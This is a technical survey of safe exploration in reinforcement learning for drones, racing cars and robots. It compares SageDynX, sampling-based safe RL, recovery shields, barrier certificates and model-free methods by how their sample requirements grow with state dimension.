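Every agent that must stay safe while learning needs an accurate model to certify an action as safe, but making the model accurate takes data from actions the agent hasn't certified yet. For example, a drone's model needs data from fast descents to predict them well, but the drone can't safely try one until the model is accurate.

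An agent can stay safe while learning if it starts with some behaviour that engineers already know to be safe and has a limit on how far the unknown dynamics can differ from what it has measured. It can then take only actions that would be safe under the worst dynamics within that limit.

### Expanding from a safe start

Suppose a drone loses lift as it descends faster, and its motors can make up for a loss of at most 3 m/s². Hovering causes no loss. If the loss changes by at most 2 m/s² for each extra 1 m/s of descent speed, every speed up to 1.5 m/s is safe. The drone descends at 1.5 m/s and measures a loss of only 0.5 m/s². Given the same bound on how fast the loss changes, speeds up to 2.75 m/s must also be safe, so the drone can go faster and measure again. If the loss at 1.5 m/s had been 3 m/s², the drone could not have safely tried a higher speed.

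When speed is the only input, a few flights are enough to explore it. With eight inputs, the edge of the region certified as safe is a seven-dimensional surface, and a single face of the unit cube has 10⁷ cells of width 0.1. If the agent assumes only a Lipschitz constant, a measurement in one cell lets it certify little beyond the neighbouring cells, so it has to expand the region cell by cell.

Two early algorithms combined this idea with Gaussian-process models. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) starts with a Lyapunov function, which resembles an energy that should fall at every step, and a controller that is safe near a resting point. A region is safe if the function falls from every state in it under every model inside the error bars. The agent takes measurements within the region, which narrows the error bars,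 and then tries to certify a larger region. The check runs over a grid of states, so its computing time grows exponentially with n_x.

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, avoid this grid by checking one plan at a time. For each step of a plan, they compute an ellipsoid that contains every state the system could be in. The ellipsoids must satisfy the constraints, and the last one must lie inside a region where a known controller is safe. If the agent can't find a new safe plan at the next step, it finishes the old one and switches to that controller.

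These methods keep the agent safe, but safety alone doesn't ensure that it learns anything. A drone that hovers forever satisfies every constraint.

### SageDynX: searching for information within safe plans

SageDynX, the algorithm of Prajapat and colleagues, comes with a proof that the agent also learns enough to act almost optimally. It runs on a single continuous trajectory, without resets. Each round has four steps:

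1. The agent keeps every transition function that lies inside its current error bars and all its earlier ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics stay in this set of plausible models throughout learning.
2. It computes the highest reward that any plausible model would allow and the highest reward that it can guarantee with a safe plan. If the gap is small enough, it stops exploring.
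3. Otherwise, it looks for an informative plan. The plan must satisfy the constraints and end in a known safe region for every plausible model and every possible value of the noise. For at least one plausible model, it must also pass through a state and action where the error bar is at least ε_d wide.
4. The agent follows the plan until it has taken a measurement where the error bar was at least ε_c wide. It then updates the model and plans again from where it is. It always has a safe way back, but it usually doesn't need to go back.

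The plan in step 3 may not take the agent to the intended state, because the agent doesn't know the dynamics. Prajapat and colleagues show that the agent learns something either way. If it ends up close to the intended state, it takes the planned measurement. If it drifts far off course, the model must have been uncertain somewhere along the way, and the agent has measured the dynamics there. The argument requires ε_d to exceed ε_c by an amount that depends on how fast errors grow along a plan.

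The number of informative plans is at most n*, the largest integer for which

n* / (β_n* · γ_n*) ≤ C / ε_c²

Here β is the confidence factor that sets the width of the error bars, and γ is the information gain summed over all state variables. For plans of H steps and noise of standard deviation σ, C is 8H/log(1 + H/σ²).

The bound has the same form as the one for exploration without safety constraints and rests on the same argument, so requiring safety doesn't change how the count depends on dimension. The count still grows exponentially with dimension for the usual kernels, because γ does. A small model class lowers the bound a great deal, but it is still large. With six state variables, 21 unknown weights divided evenly among them, H = 20, B = 1, σ = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and ε_c = 0.1, the bound is about 50 million plans, or three years of flying with a time step of 0.1 seconds.

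### What SageDynX can't guarantee

Noise limits the accuracy the theorem can guarantee. The agent is only sure to find plans that would stay safe with a margin of ε, and ε must be at least some multiple of the noise bound, the largest value the noise can take. Suppose the controlled system neither amplifies nor damps errors (L = 1), and the width of the error bars changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. For 20-step plans, the formulas in the proof then require ε to be about 1,460 times the noise bound. A noise bound of 0.001 gives a margin of about 1.5, which is more than the full range of an input scaled from 0 to 1. The agent is still safe, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it finds any useful plan.

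Without noise, the engineer can make the margin as small as they like, but a smaller margin requires a more accurate model. In the same example, a margin of 0.5 requires ε_c to be about 0.0003, so 1/ε_c² is about 10⁷. Safety therefore requires more samples, because the agent needs a much more accurate model to certify a plan than the size of the margin suggests.

The agent also can't find safe policies that are cut off from its starting point by unsafe ones. For example, a rotorcraft can sink into its own wake at certain descent speeds, and a policy that passes through those speeds quickly might be safe. But if every gradual change from hovering to that policy goes through policies that linger at those speeds, a cautious agent never reaches it. This applies to any algorithm that only executes policies it has certified as safe, since finding an isolated safe policy would take a risky trial.

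Finally, the theorem assumes that a known controller keeps the system inside the safe region for every plausible model, and that the agent can steer between any two states in that region. The reward guarantee also requires the agent to already know the dynamics inside the region to within ε_c for every action.

### Tests on a simulated car and drone

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated racing car with four state variables and a planar drone with six, each with two action variables. The car had to follow a track, and the drone had to trace a heart shape in wind. They compared SageDynX with a controller that never updated its model and a two-stage method that explored (for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car) before pursuing the task. Over ten random seeds, SageDynX's total tracking error, relative to a controller that knew the true dynamics, was about a tenth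 of the others'. It broke no constraints. Computing one plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds, within its 60-millisecond time step.

The drone followed its path closely within a few hundred steps, far sooner than the millions of plans in the bound. The bound covers the worst case, and the tests were easier. Their models were weighted sums of known features, nine for the car and 21 for the drone, so the agent had only a few weights to learn. An agent using a squared-exponential kernel over all eight inputs would have had to learn from a much larger class of functions.

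The planner in these tests also checked safety against only 15 randomly drawn models, rather than every plausible model. A formal guarantee would have required stricter constraints to cover the gaps between those 15 models, and the experiments left these constraints out. The evidence for safety is therefore that ten runs had no violations, which is statistically consistent with a violation rate of up to 26% per run.

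### Checking a finite set of imagined models

Vignola and colleagues give a formal guarantee for this shortcut in their algorithm, Sampling-Based Safe RL. Before learning starts, the algorithm samples M complete transition functions from the Gaussian process. In every episode, the agent chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost stays below the limit in all M models. As real data arrive, the algorithm clips each function to keep it inside the error bars. If at least one of the functions is within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, a policy that is safe in all of them is also safe in reality, as long as the cost limit is slightly stricter to allow for ζ.

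The agent must also choose policies that are informative enough. Many algorithms add a bonus to the reward for visiting uncertain states, and engineers have to tune its size. Vignola and colleagues instead require the total uncertainty along the predicted trajectory to exceed a threshold. If the most rewarding safe policy meets the threshold, the agent uses that policy. When no safe policy still meets the threshold, the agent has learned enough and stops exploring.

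The number of functions needed to contain a close one with probability 1 − δ is about

M ≈ log(1/δ) · exp(d_x · (B²/2 + φ(ζ)))

where d_x is their symbol for the state dimension n_x, and B bounds how far the true dynamics are from the prior model. The term φ(ζ) measures how unlikely a random function is to stay within ζ of zero everywhere. The exponential comes from having to match every state variable at once. For B = 1 and φ = 1, the chance that one draw is close to the truth for a single variable is at least e^−1.5, or 22%. For twelve variables, it is 0.22 multiplied by itself twelve times, which is about 1.5 in 100 million.

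| State variables | Functions to draw (B = 1, φ = 1, δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 24,000 |
| 12 | 2 × 10⁸ |

These functions exist only in the computer, so drawing more of them takes computing time but no flights. The table therefore doesn't show how much real data the agent needs. The number of real episodes has a separate bound of order γ³/ε², which depends on dimension through the information gain.

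The value φ = 1 is also optimistic. The cost limit must be tightened by an amount that grows with the square of the episode length, so ζ has to be tiny for the starting policy to still meet the limit. With four state variables, 20-step episodes, noise of 0.1, a cost of at most 1 per step, and a starting policy whose expected cost is 1 below the original limit, ζ must be below 0.000125. If the prior standard deviation is 1, a random function has a probability of only 0.0001 of being that close to zero at even a single input, so φ is at least 9.2. M is then at least 2 × 10¹⁷. A more accurate prior model would reduce this number.

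The guarantee is also weaker than SageDynX's because it limits only the expected cost of each episode, so a single run can still exceed that limit.

### How the sampling method performed

In simulated tests, Vignola and colleagues used far fewer functions. With M = 30, the agent learned to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, and stayed within the cost limit in every episode over five seeds. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks, which suggests that checking several models protects the agent. For the theorem to hold at δ = 0.05 with M = 30, each draw would need about a 10% chance of being close enough to the truth. In the main experiments, they also sampled each transition separately instead of drawing complete functions, a faster method that the theorem doesn't cover.

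Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets, so for bigger systems the agent used an ensemble of five neural networks. Vignola and colleagues describe this version as a heuristic without the formal guarantee. They ran it 25 times on each of five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, and it stayed within the safety limit throughout online learning. A standard model-based method without the extra caution exceeded the limit in some tasks.

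They also tested the ensemble version on a remote-controlled racing car that had to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres. The car has seven state variables and two action variables, but its sensors and motors respond with a delay, so the networks also received recent measurements and commands, for 45 inputs in all. Over 75 episodes, the car improved on its starting policy and kept the kinetic energy it lost in collisions within a set limit, which allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that used only the ensemble's average prediction lost more energy in collisions. The results are encouraging evidence that the approach works on hardware, but three repetitions are too few to show that serious crashes are rare.

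### Learning which controls are safe

An agent could also learn which ways of acting are safe without learning a one-step model. In the method of Brogat-Motte and colleagues, a control is a complete rule for acting during one run, described by m numbers, such as the directions in which a robot accelerates. The agent starts with one control that engineers know to be safe. It runs this control many times to estimate how the states are distributed at a given moment, then uses that distribution to estimate the probability of being in the safe region. A kernel model predicts this probability for similar controls. The agent then picks the control and moment it is least certain about, among those whose predicted safety remains high enough after subtracting the error bar. The system must also return to its starting conditions after each run, so the agent learns the probability of a successful reset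 in the same way.

Let N be the number of iterations, each of which tries one control, and let ν be the smoothness of the state distribution (roughly, its number of bounded derivatives). The method needs N of order η^−(2+(m+1)/ν) to bring the uncertainty below η. This is the usual count for learning a function of m + 1 variables, the m numbers plus time, and the state dimension doesn't appear in it.

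The state dimension returns in the number of trajectories that the agent must run for every control, which is of order

N^((2ν+n_x)/(2ν−n_x))

The formula requires ν to be greater than n_x/2. The table uses η = 0.1 and m = 2, with all constants set to 1.

| State variables | Smoothness ν | Iterations | Trajectories per control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 560 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 6 | 6 | 320 | 3 × 10⁷ |
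| 6 | 12 | 180 | 6,000 |
| 12 | 12 | 180 | 6 × 10⁶ |
| 12 | 24 | 130 | 3,000 |

Doubling the number of state variables at ν = 12 means that evaluating each control takes a thousand times as many runs. Most of these runs go to estimating the whole distribution of the state. Counting the safe runs would avoid estimating the distribution, and about N runs per control would then give the accuracy that the proof requires.

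The safety guarantee applies to each moment separately. With a tolerance of 10%, the system must have at least a 90% probability of being in the safe region at every moment. The guarantee would still hold if every run spent a tenth of its time outside the region, provided those times were spread evenly across runs. This tolerance is a problem on real machines because learning takes so many runs. With six state variables and ν = 12, it takes about a million, and about 100,000 of them could be outside the safe region at any given moment.

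Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle with two position and two velocity variables, in an area with strong random disturbances in one part. Each control consisted of two directions, and the agent tried 1,000 controls. The learned model then predicted how safe other controls were across the whole range. Stricter limits made these predictions much worse:

| Allowed probability of being unsafe | Mean squared error of predicted safety |
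|---|---|
| No limit | 0.0023 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 |

Always guessing a probability of 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25, so the predictions under all three limits were worse than this constant guess. The theorem guarantees accuracy only for controls the agent has certified, so these errors don't contradict it. This kind of kernel model predicts values near zero at points far from its data, so it probably rated many safe but unexplored controls as dangerous. Stricter limits let the agent explore less of the range.

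### A shield with a backup controller

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) lets the learned policy propose any action and adds a shield that can overrule it. The shield needs a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while the backup controller is running. Before each action, the shield predicts the states that would follow if the system took the proposed action and then switched to the backup controller. If the predicted states, including their uncertainty, all satisfy the constraints and end up in the invariant set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller acts immediately.

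The failure probabilities allowed at each step add up over an episode. In the largest test, each step had a tolerance of 0.0001 and an episode had 1,000 steps, so the theorem guarantees a safe episode with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee assumes that the model's error bars are correct and that the predicted states are roughly Gaussian.

By the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every test episode in all ten simulated environments, over five runs each. Early in training, it committed safety violations despite having a backup controller and an invariant set, because the error bars weren't yet reliable. With little data, the shield's estimate of whether the system could return to the invariant set was also sometimes wrong.

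The test with the most state variables used the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables and three action variables. The robot earns a reward for staying upright and for moving forward. The shield overruled the learned policy at every step. The robot stayed upright for the whole episode and collected the full reward of 1,000 for doing so, but it gained nothing from learning. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the difficulty of finding a large enough invariant set for a system with complicated contact dynamics. A linear controller that can balance the robot near one posture is of little help in recovering from a hop.

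### Where the safe start comes from

All of these methods need prior knowledge, and their sample bounds don't count the data needed to acquire it. In the SageDynX experiments, the initial data came from a grid with two values for each state and action variable. This grid has 64 points for the car and 256 for the planar drone, and it would have 65,536 for the full drone, which has sixteen inputs. The planar drone's grid covered the whole permitted range, including extreme pitch angles. Sampling those angles is safe in a simulator, but a real drone would have to fly at them before it had a model to keep it safe.

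Vignola and colleagues' racing car began with 25,000 transitions recorded from a safe but suboptimal policy. At 60 measurements a second, that is about seven minutes of driving, so a modest amount of ordinary data can be enough if a safe policy already exists. For the simulated benchmark tasks, the initial data came from a policy that could itself be unsafe. The agent then stayed within the limit while learning online, but collecting such data on a real robot might already have caused the accidents that safe exploration should prevent.

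Neither data set can establish that the formal requirement is met. Vignola and colleagues' theorem assumes a starting policy that is safe for every function inside the initial error bars, however irregular. If those bars allow an error of 10 cm in each predicted position, the policy must remain safe even if the real position is off by 10 cm in the worst direction at every step. An accurate simulator makes this requirement easier to satisfy, provided the engineer can justify the claimed accuracy.

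The hard part of Goodall and Belardinelli's shield is computing the backup controller and its invariant set. The Hopper's controller came from a linear approximation of the simulator's equations. A designer without those equations would need another way to know how the robot moves.

### More samples, more knowledge or more caution

Each guarantee puts the cost of a larger state in a different place.

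| Method | Needed at the start | What becomes expensive | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SageDynX (Prajapat and colleagues) | A safe region valid for all plausible models | Real samples | Every step |
| Sampling-Based Safe RL (Vignola and colleagues) | A policy that is safe for all initial models | Computer-drawn models and real episodes | Expected cost of each episode |
| Learning safe controls (Brogat-Motte and colleagues) | One safe control and a way to reset | Real trajectories per control | Probability of being safe at each moment |
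| Recovery-based shielding (Goodall and Belardinelli) | A backup controller and its invariant set | Finding a large enough invariant set | The whole run, once the error bars are correct |

An engineer can trade off prior knowledge, caution and real samples. More prior knowledge, such as a better simulator or a short list of unknown constants, reduces the number of samples needed and the number of models to check, but the safety guarantee no longer holds if that knowledge is wrong. With less prior knowledge, the agent can stay safe by being more cautious, but it may then do little more than its backup controller already could. Real samples can replace some of that caution, but only in regions the agent can reach safely, and each sample replaces much less of it as the number of inputs grows.

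## Does safe behaviour need a model that is accurate everywhere?

A drone that only flies between two landing pads doesn't need a model of inverted flight. SageDynX already uses this fact by stopping exploration once it can guarantee nearly the best reward that any plausible model allows. An engineer could go further by testing the behaviour instead of the model, learning only the part of the dynamics that affects decisions, or doing without a model. These approaches avoid some of the exponential sample counts, but they often still depend on the state dimension in other ways.

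### Testing one fixed policy

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of its flights. The chance that N independent flights all succeed is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when N is about 3/p, regardless of the state dimension. If 3,000 flights in a row succeed, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001. At 20 seconds per flight, the test takes about 17 hours.

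In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) applied such a test to simulated systems with two and eight state variables. In both cases, 1,000 safe runs bounded the failure rate at 1.1% with 99.999% confidence. The test also works when some runs fail. In a harder version of the two-variable system, about 1.3% of runs were unsafe, and the bound rose to 3.8%.

However, the result holds only for the conditions of the test. If 1% of the test flights were windy, a policy with an overall failure rate of 0.1% could fail in 10% of windy flights. In a season when half of all flights are windy, that policy would fail in 5% of all flights.

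The result also holds only for the policy the engineer tested, whereas a learning agent keeps changing its policy. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 policies that each fail in exactly 0.1% of flights. About 50 will pass the 3,000-flight test by luck. To be 95% sure that no such policy passes, the engineer needs about 9,900 flights for each, or 9.9 million in total. With an accurate model, the engineer could evaluate all 1,000 policies without any more flights.

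Finally, the test itself isn't safe. A policy that fails on 1% of flights would crash about 30 times in 3,000 flights. Engineers can run the test in a simulator instead, but the measured failure rate applies to the real drone only if the simulator is accurate.

### A band around the predictions

Conformal prediction puts a band around a model's predictions and guarantees how often the truth lies inside it, however poor the model is. For example:

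1. The engineer fits a model to one set of flights.
2. The model predicts 99 new flights under the same policy, and the engineer records the largest prediction error in each.
3. The engineer sorts these errors and takes the 95th smallest as the width of the band on each side of the prediction.
4. The next flight stays inside the band with a probability of at least 95%, because its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking.

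Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, their survey of methods that derive safety guarantees from data, that the standard guarantee is marginal. It averages over both the flights used to set the width and the next flight. About one in twenty sets of 99 flights gives a band that contains at most 91% of future flights. Other versions of the method guarantee a minimum coverage for the particular band, with a chosen confidence.

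A guarantee that holds on average over all planned flights may also fail for the flights that a safety check approves. Suppose the drone flies only when the whole band lies in the safe region, which happens for 10% of planned flights. The guarantee allows 5% of all planned flights to leave their bands. These could all be among the approved flights, in which case half of the approved flights could be unsafe.

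The error band gets wider as the state dimension grows, although the number of flights needed to set its width stays the same. After 10⁵ training samples, the worst-case rate for Lipschitz dynamics gives a one-step error of about 0.32 for the planar drone and 0.53 for the full drone, in units where each input runs from 0 to 1. A band that wide would still be valid, but most plans would fail the check.

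The method also assumes that the next flight is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that their order carries no information. A planner that uses the band to choose new manoeuvres breaks this assumption, because the new flights no longer resemble the earlier ones used to set its width.

### Designs that pass every sampled test

The scenario approach designs something, such as a plan or a safety function, by optimising it against sampled outcomes. The design has q adjustable numbers. The engineer draws N independent outcomes and looks for the best design that satisfies the constraints in all of them. If the optimisation problem is convex, the number of samples needed is at most about

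N ≈ (2/p) · (q + ln(1/δ))

With confidence 1 − δ, the design then violates the constraints in at most a fraction p of new outcomes. The formula includes the term q because a design with more adjustable numbers can fit the sampled outcomes more closely without doing well on new ones. When q = 0, the formula is the same as the one for testing a fixed policy, except for a factor of two.

The state dimension affects the number of samples through q, the number of coefficients. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients in two variables, 210 in six and 1,820 in twelve. For p = δ = 0.01, these polynomials need about 4,000, 43,000 and 365,000 samples. For a fixed degree, the number of samples grows polynomially with the state dimension.

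For neural networks, the optimisation isn't convex and q can be very large. Rickard and colleagues avoid counting parameters by finding a small subset of the trajectories that would have produced the same network on its own, and their bound depends on the size of this subset. With 1,000 trajectories, the failure rate of their safety functions was guaranteed to be at most 4.4% for the two-variable system and 1.9% for the eight-variable one. The larger system was probably easier because its starting states and unsafe states were easy to separate. In the version with some unsafe runs, the bound was 39%, ten times the figure from counting failures.

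Samari and colleagues point out that each independent sample requires a separate run of the system, which is slow and costly on real equipment. They consider the approach mainly suitable for simulators.

### Safety for all future time

A test of 20-second flights doesn't show what happens after 20 seconds. Repeating a short guarantee doesn't solve this problem, because even small failure probabilities add up over many flights.

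In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) assume that the engineer knows the dynamics and the full range of possible disturbances, but not how likely each disturbance is. They prove that a system has a positive chance of staying in a bounded safe region forever only if the region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set that no sequence of possible disturbances can push the system out of. If there is no such set, then from every safe state some sequence of gusts can drive the drone out of the region. Such a sequence has at least some minimum chance of occurring within a fixed time, so the drone will eventually leave.

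The method therefore computes a robust invariant set from the dynamics, then uses sampled disturbances to bound the probability of failing to reach that set safely within a limited time. The samples remove the need to know the disturbance distribution, but computing the set still requires accurate dynamics.

### Barrier functions and the gaps between samples

A barrier function h assigns every state a number that is positive at every unsafe state and at most zero at every allowed starting state. If no step of the controlled system can take h from zero or below to above zero, the system never becomes unsafe. To check this condition, the engineer needs to know only that h is at most zero at the next state, not exactly what that state is.

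Checking the condition at random states can show that it holds for most states, but not that it holds for all of them. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) gives a bound on the violations that the samples can miss. If N random samples all pass, then with confidence 1 − δ, the states that violate the condition fill at most a fraction 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)) of the region. For a million samples and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.0012%. In high dimensions, however, a region with a tiny volume can still be wide. The table compares the sample count from the scenario formula with the radius of the largest ball that could fit into the missed fraction of a unit cube.

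| State variables | Samples for a degree-4 polynomial, p = 0.01 | Radius of ball missed by a million samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 43,000 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 365,000 | 0.38 |

With twelve variables, the missed ball could span three quarters of the range of every variable. A randomly chosen state would rarely fall inside it, but a planner or a steady wind could take the drone there.

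The engineer can use a Lipschitz constant to rule out violations between samples. Mulagaleti and Del Prete require the condition to hold at each sample with a margin. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the quantity they check can change per unit of distance, so a large enough margin at a sample guarantees that the condition also holds in a small ball around it. These balls must cover the whole region. Halving their radius requires 2^n_x times as many samples, so the number of samples grows exponentially with n_x.

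One test of the method used a simulated system with two state variables that had to stay out of a small disc and inside a larger one. With a margin of 0.01, every state had to be within about 0.003 of a sample. An even grid took between 2.1 and 2.8 million samples, depending on the strength of the certified condition. The grid can be coarser where h is far below zero, which reduced the count to between 110,000 and 270,000. The even grid had over 1,400 points per variable, and the spacing that took 2.8 million samples for two variables would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ for six.

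Rickard and colleagues found similar growth when they ran an earlier Lipschitz-based method. For a motor with two state variables, that method needed 257,149 pairs of consecutive states to certify with 99% confidence that the motor was always safe. Their own method used 1,000 trajectories, but each trajectory contains many pairs, and the method guaranteed only that the failure rate was at most 1%. For a system with four variables, the earlier method guaranteed a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰ even with 10¹⁹ samples.

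Random systems need even more data. In *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021), the number of samples depends on the number of coefficients in h and a violation level of (ε/L)^n_x, where ε is a tolerance and L is a Lipschitz constant. For six variables and ε/L = 0.1, this level is one in a million, and a degree-4 polynomial h needs about 4 × 10⁸ samples. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) also requires repeated transitions from each sampled state to estimate the average value of h after one step.

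All these guarantees depend on the Lipschitz constant. Mulagaleti and Del Prete estimate the constant of the dynamics from the steepest change between sampled pairs of states, which can only underestimate it. If the system changes more steeply elsewhere, the certified balls are too large, and the certificate could be wrong.

Known structure reduces the number of samples needed here, just as it does when learning f. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (2026) needed only one 20-step experiment to certify a safe set for a simulated system with three state variables, because the form of the nonlinearity was already known. Samari and colleagues describe another helpful property, monotonicity. In a monotone system, if one state starts at least as high as another in every variable, it remains at least as high in every variable. Heat flow between rooms is monotone because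 a warmer room never makes its neighbours colder. If a building stays within its temperature limits from both the coldest and the hottest starting state, it also does so from every state in between under the same weather. Checking this takes two runs for any number of rooms, even 1,200.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a computing problem

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also uses a grid that grows exponentially with n_x, but its points cost computing time and memory instead of data. The method starts from known dynamics and a safety requirement g(x) ≤ 0. It computes a function V(x), the largest value that g will ever reach if the controller always acts as well as possible and the disturbances are always as bad as possible:

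V(x) = max( g(x), min_u max_w V(f(x, u) + w) )

The computer starts with V = g and applies this equation repeatedly until V stops changing. The system can stay safe forever from exactly the states where V is at most zero. For the drone that climbs at 2 m/s just 10 cm below its ceiling, g is −0.1 but V is at least 0.1, because the drone can't stop in time.

With 50 grid points per variable and four bytes per point, storing V takes about 60 gigabytes for the planar drone and a billion terabytes for the full drone. An engineer who knows f can try an algorithm that needs no grid, such as sum-of-squares programming, which searches directly for a polynomial barrier function. When f is unknown and merely Lipschitz, no algorithm can make up for missing data.

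### Accuracy near the planned path

A model could be accurate only near the paths the agent intends to follow, and a backup controller could handle everything else. How much data this saves depends on how far disturbances can push the system off its path.

Suppose a planar drone's path crosses ten cells of width 0.1, and disturbances can push the drone one cell to either side in each of the other seven dimensions. The tube around the path then contains 10 × 3⁷, or about 22,000 cells, compared with 10⁸ in the whole cube. For the full drone's sixteen inputs, the tube contains 1.4 × 10⁸ cells instead of 10¹⁶. The number of cells in the tube still triples with every added input.

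Smoothness can remove this growth if the tube is narrow. If the second derivative of f is at most 1 in every direction, a linear approximation is wrong by at most 0.005 within a distance of 0.1. The approximation has 9 coefficients per output with 8 inputs and 17 with 16, so the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to d. Good feedback keeps the tube narrow, so it helps with learning the model as well as following the path.

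The backup controller has to work wherever the system might leave the tube. In Goodall and Belardinelli's shield, the model must also be accurate along the recovery path from each proposed action to the invariant set.

The dimension also affects the size of the region that the shield has to check. Goodall and Belardinelli surround each predicted state with an ellipsoid and take its radius from the normal distribution for a single variable, which gives 3.7 standard deviations for a tolerance of 0.0001. In the Hopper's 11 dimensions, an ellipsoid of that radius contains only about 76% of a Gaussian distribution, and containing 99.99% would take a radius of 6.1. The smaller ellipsoid is still large enough for one flat limit, such as a ceiling, because only one direction matters there. But an invariant set with many sides has many limits, and the chances of crossing them add up, so the shield's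 stated failure probability is too low unless the calculation allows for the number of sides.

### Predicting only what affects the decision

If a drone only has to stay below a ceiling, its model can leave out horizontal position and velocity. This reduces the planar drone's model from eight inputs to six, and the Lipschitz count from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸. But the smaller model can't predict a collision with a wall if someone adds one later.

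Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, make this idea precise with a measure of model error. They choose a set of test functions of the next state and reward, and compare each function's average under the model with its average in reality. The largest difference is the model's misfit. Total variation and Wasserstein distance correspond to two very large sets of test functions. A smaller set leaves out errors that don't change any of the chosen averages.

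Suppose the only test function is a known cost c(x'), such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The learner then has to estimate only the average cost after each state and action. This is a regression with d inputs, so the number of samples required still depends on d but no longer on the number of next-state variables. If the average cost is Lipschitz and the allowed error is 0.1, learning it for the planar drone takes about 10¹⁰ samples, compared with about 10¹⁶ for learning the whole next-state distribution in total variation.

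For decisions that affect many later steps, the relevant test function is the value function, which gives the total future cost from each state. The agent doesn't know this function at the start because it depends on the dynamics. It can test against every value function its candidate models imply, but if there are many, it must again predict many features of the next state.

The misfit also depends on which states it is averaged over. Sun and colleagues use the states that the best policy of some candidate model visits in the real system, so a wrong model can have no misfit under one policy and a large misfit under another. For a safety constraint, this means a decision-focused model could omit the floor's effect on the drone until the agent considers a policy that flies near the floor.

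### Learning without a model

Q-learning estimates the total future reward of each action in each state without first learning f. *Stochastic Lipschitz Q-Learning* (Zhu and Dunson, 2019) analyses a version for continuous states and actions. The algorithm divides the space of states and actions into cells and stores one estimate per cell. The estimates are deliberately optimistic where data are scarce, and the algorithm always takes the action with the highest estimate. It splits a cell in half along every dimension after enough visits, so the most promising regions get the finest cells.

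Over K episodes, the algorithm's regret is at most of order

K^((d+1)/(d+2)) · √(H³)

up to logarithmic factors. Zhu and Dunson state a lower bound of the same order. Ignoring the horizon H and other constants, reducing the average loss per episode to 0.1 takes 10¹⁰ episodes for the planar drone and 10¹⁸ for the full drone. These are the same numbers as for learning a Lipschitz f, except that they count episodes instead of transitions.

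Without noise, the agent needs only one visit per cell. Yang, Ni and Wang (2019), in *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret*, prove a regret bound for deterministic systems that grows as K^((d−1)/d) over K episodes, along with a nearly matching lower bound. In eight dimensions, reaching an average regret of 0.1 per episode then takes about 10⁸ episodes. Here d is the doubling dimension, which measures intrinsic dimension by how many small balls cover the space, so it can be far below the number of recorded variables.

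Smoothness also reduces the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy. Maran and colleagues estimate value functions directly, and their method uses about ε^−(2+d/β) samples, the same exponent as for learning f, with a constant that grows exponentially with both d and the horizon.

The algorithm approximates each value function by a sum of sine and cosine waves up to frequency M. This takes about M^d coefficients and leaves an error of about M^−β. In earlier methods, learning could multiply that error by the square root of the number of coefficients, which gives M^(d/2−β). If d is greater than 2β, adding more waves then makes the result worse. Maran and colleagues avoid this by randomly shifting the states and actions at which they query a simulator. A suitably weighted average of the outcomes is a smoothed value function that a finite sum of waves represents exactly. A real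 drone can't start from arbitrary states, so this method doesn't apply directly to learning in flight. The engineer must also know the smoothness β. Assuming too little smoothness wastes samples, and assuming too much removes the guarantee.

An agent without a model also can't predict an accident it hasn't experienced. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with two model-free methods that limit the expected cost of unsafe behaviour. At the end of training, one of them, Constrained Policy Optimization, was safe in every test episode in two of the ten environments and in 90% to 99.5% of episodes in the others. The second, a version of the PPO algorithm with a penalty for unsafe behaviour, was never safe in four environments, including the Hopper. The shield started with a ready-made backup controller, so the comparison shows the value of that prior knowledge as much as that of a model.

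### When a model saves exponentially many samples

For Lipschitz systems, the number of samples needed grows with similar exponents whether or not the learner uses a model. Sun and colleagues show that the sample counts for the two approaches can differ enormously in factored systems, where each state variable depends directly on only a few others.

Dependencies between variables spread over time. In a row of twelve rooms, each room's temperature depends on at most three rooms after one step, but on all twelve after eleven steps. The value function may therefore depend on every variable in a complicated way, even though the transition model is a collection of simple functions. An agent that learns these simple functions can compute the value function from them, whereas learning the value function directly misses the simple structure.

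Sun and colleagues construct a family of deterministic problems with H steps and H state variables. Each variable has four possible values and depends on only one other variable. A model-based algorithm finds a near-optimal policy with polynomially many trajectories. Every algorithm that is model-free by their definition needs on the order of 2^H trajectories on at least one problem in the family (2^H is about 10¹⁵ for H = 50). With fewer trajectories, it has at least a one-in-three chance of choosing a policy that falls short of the best by more than half of the maximum reward.

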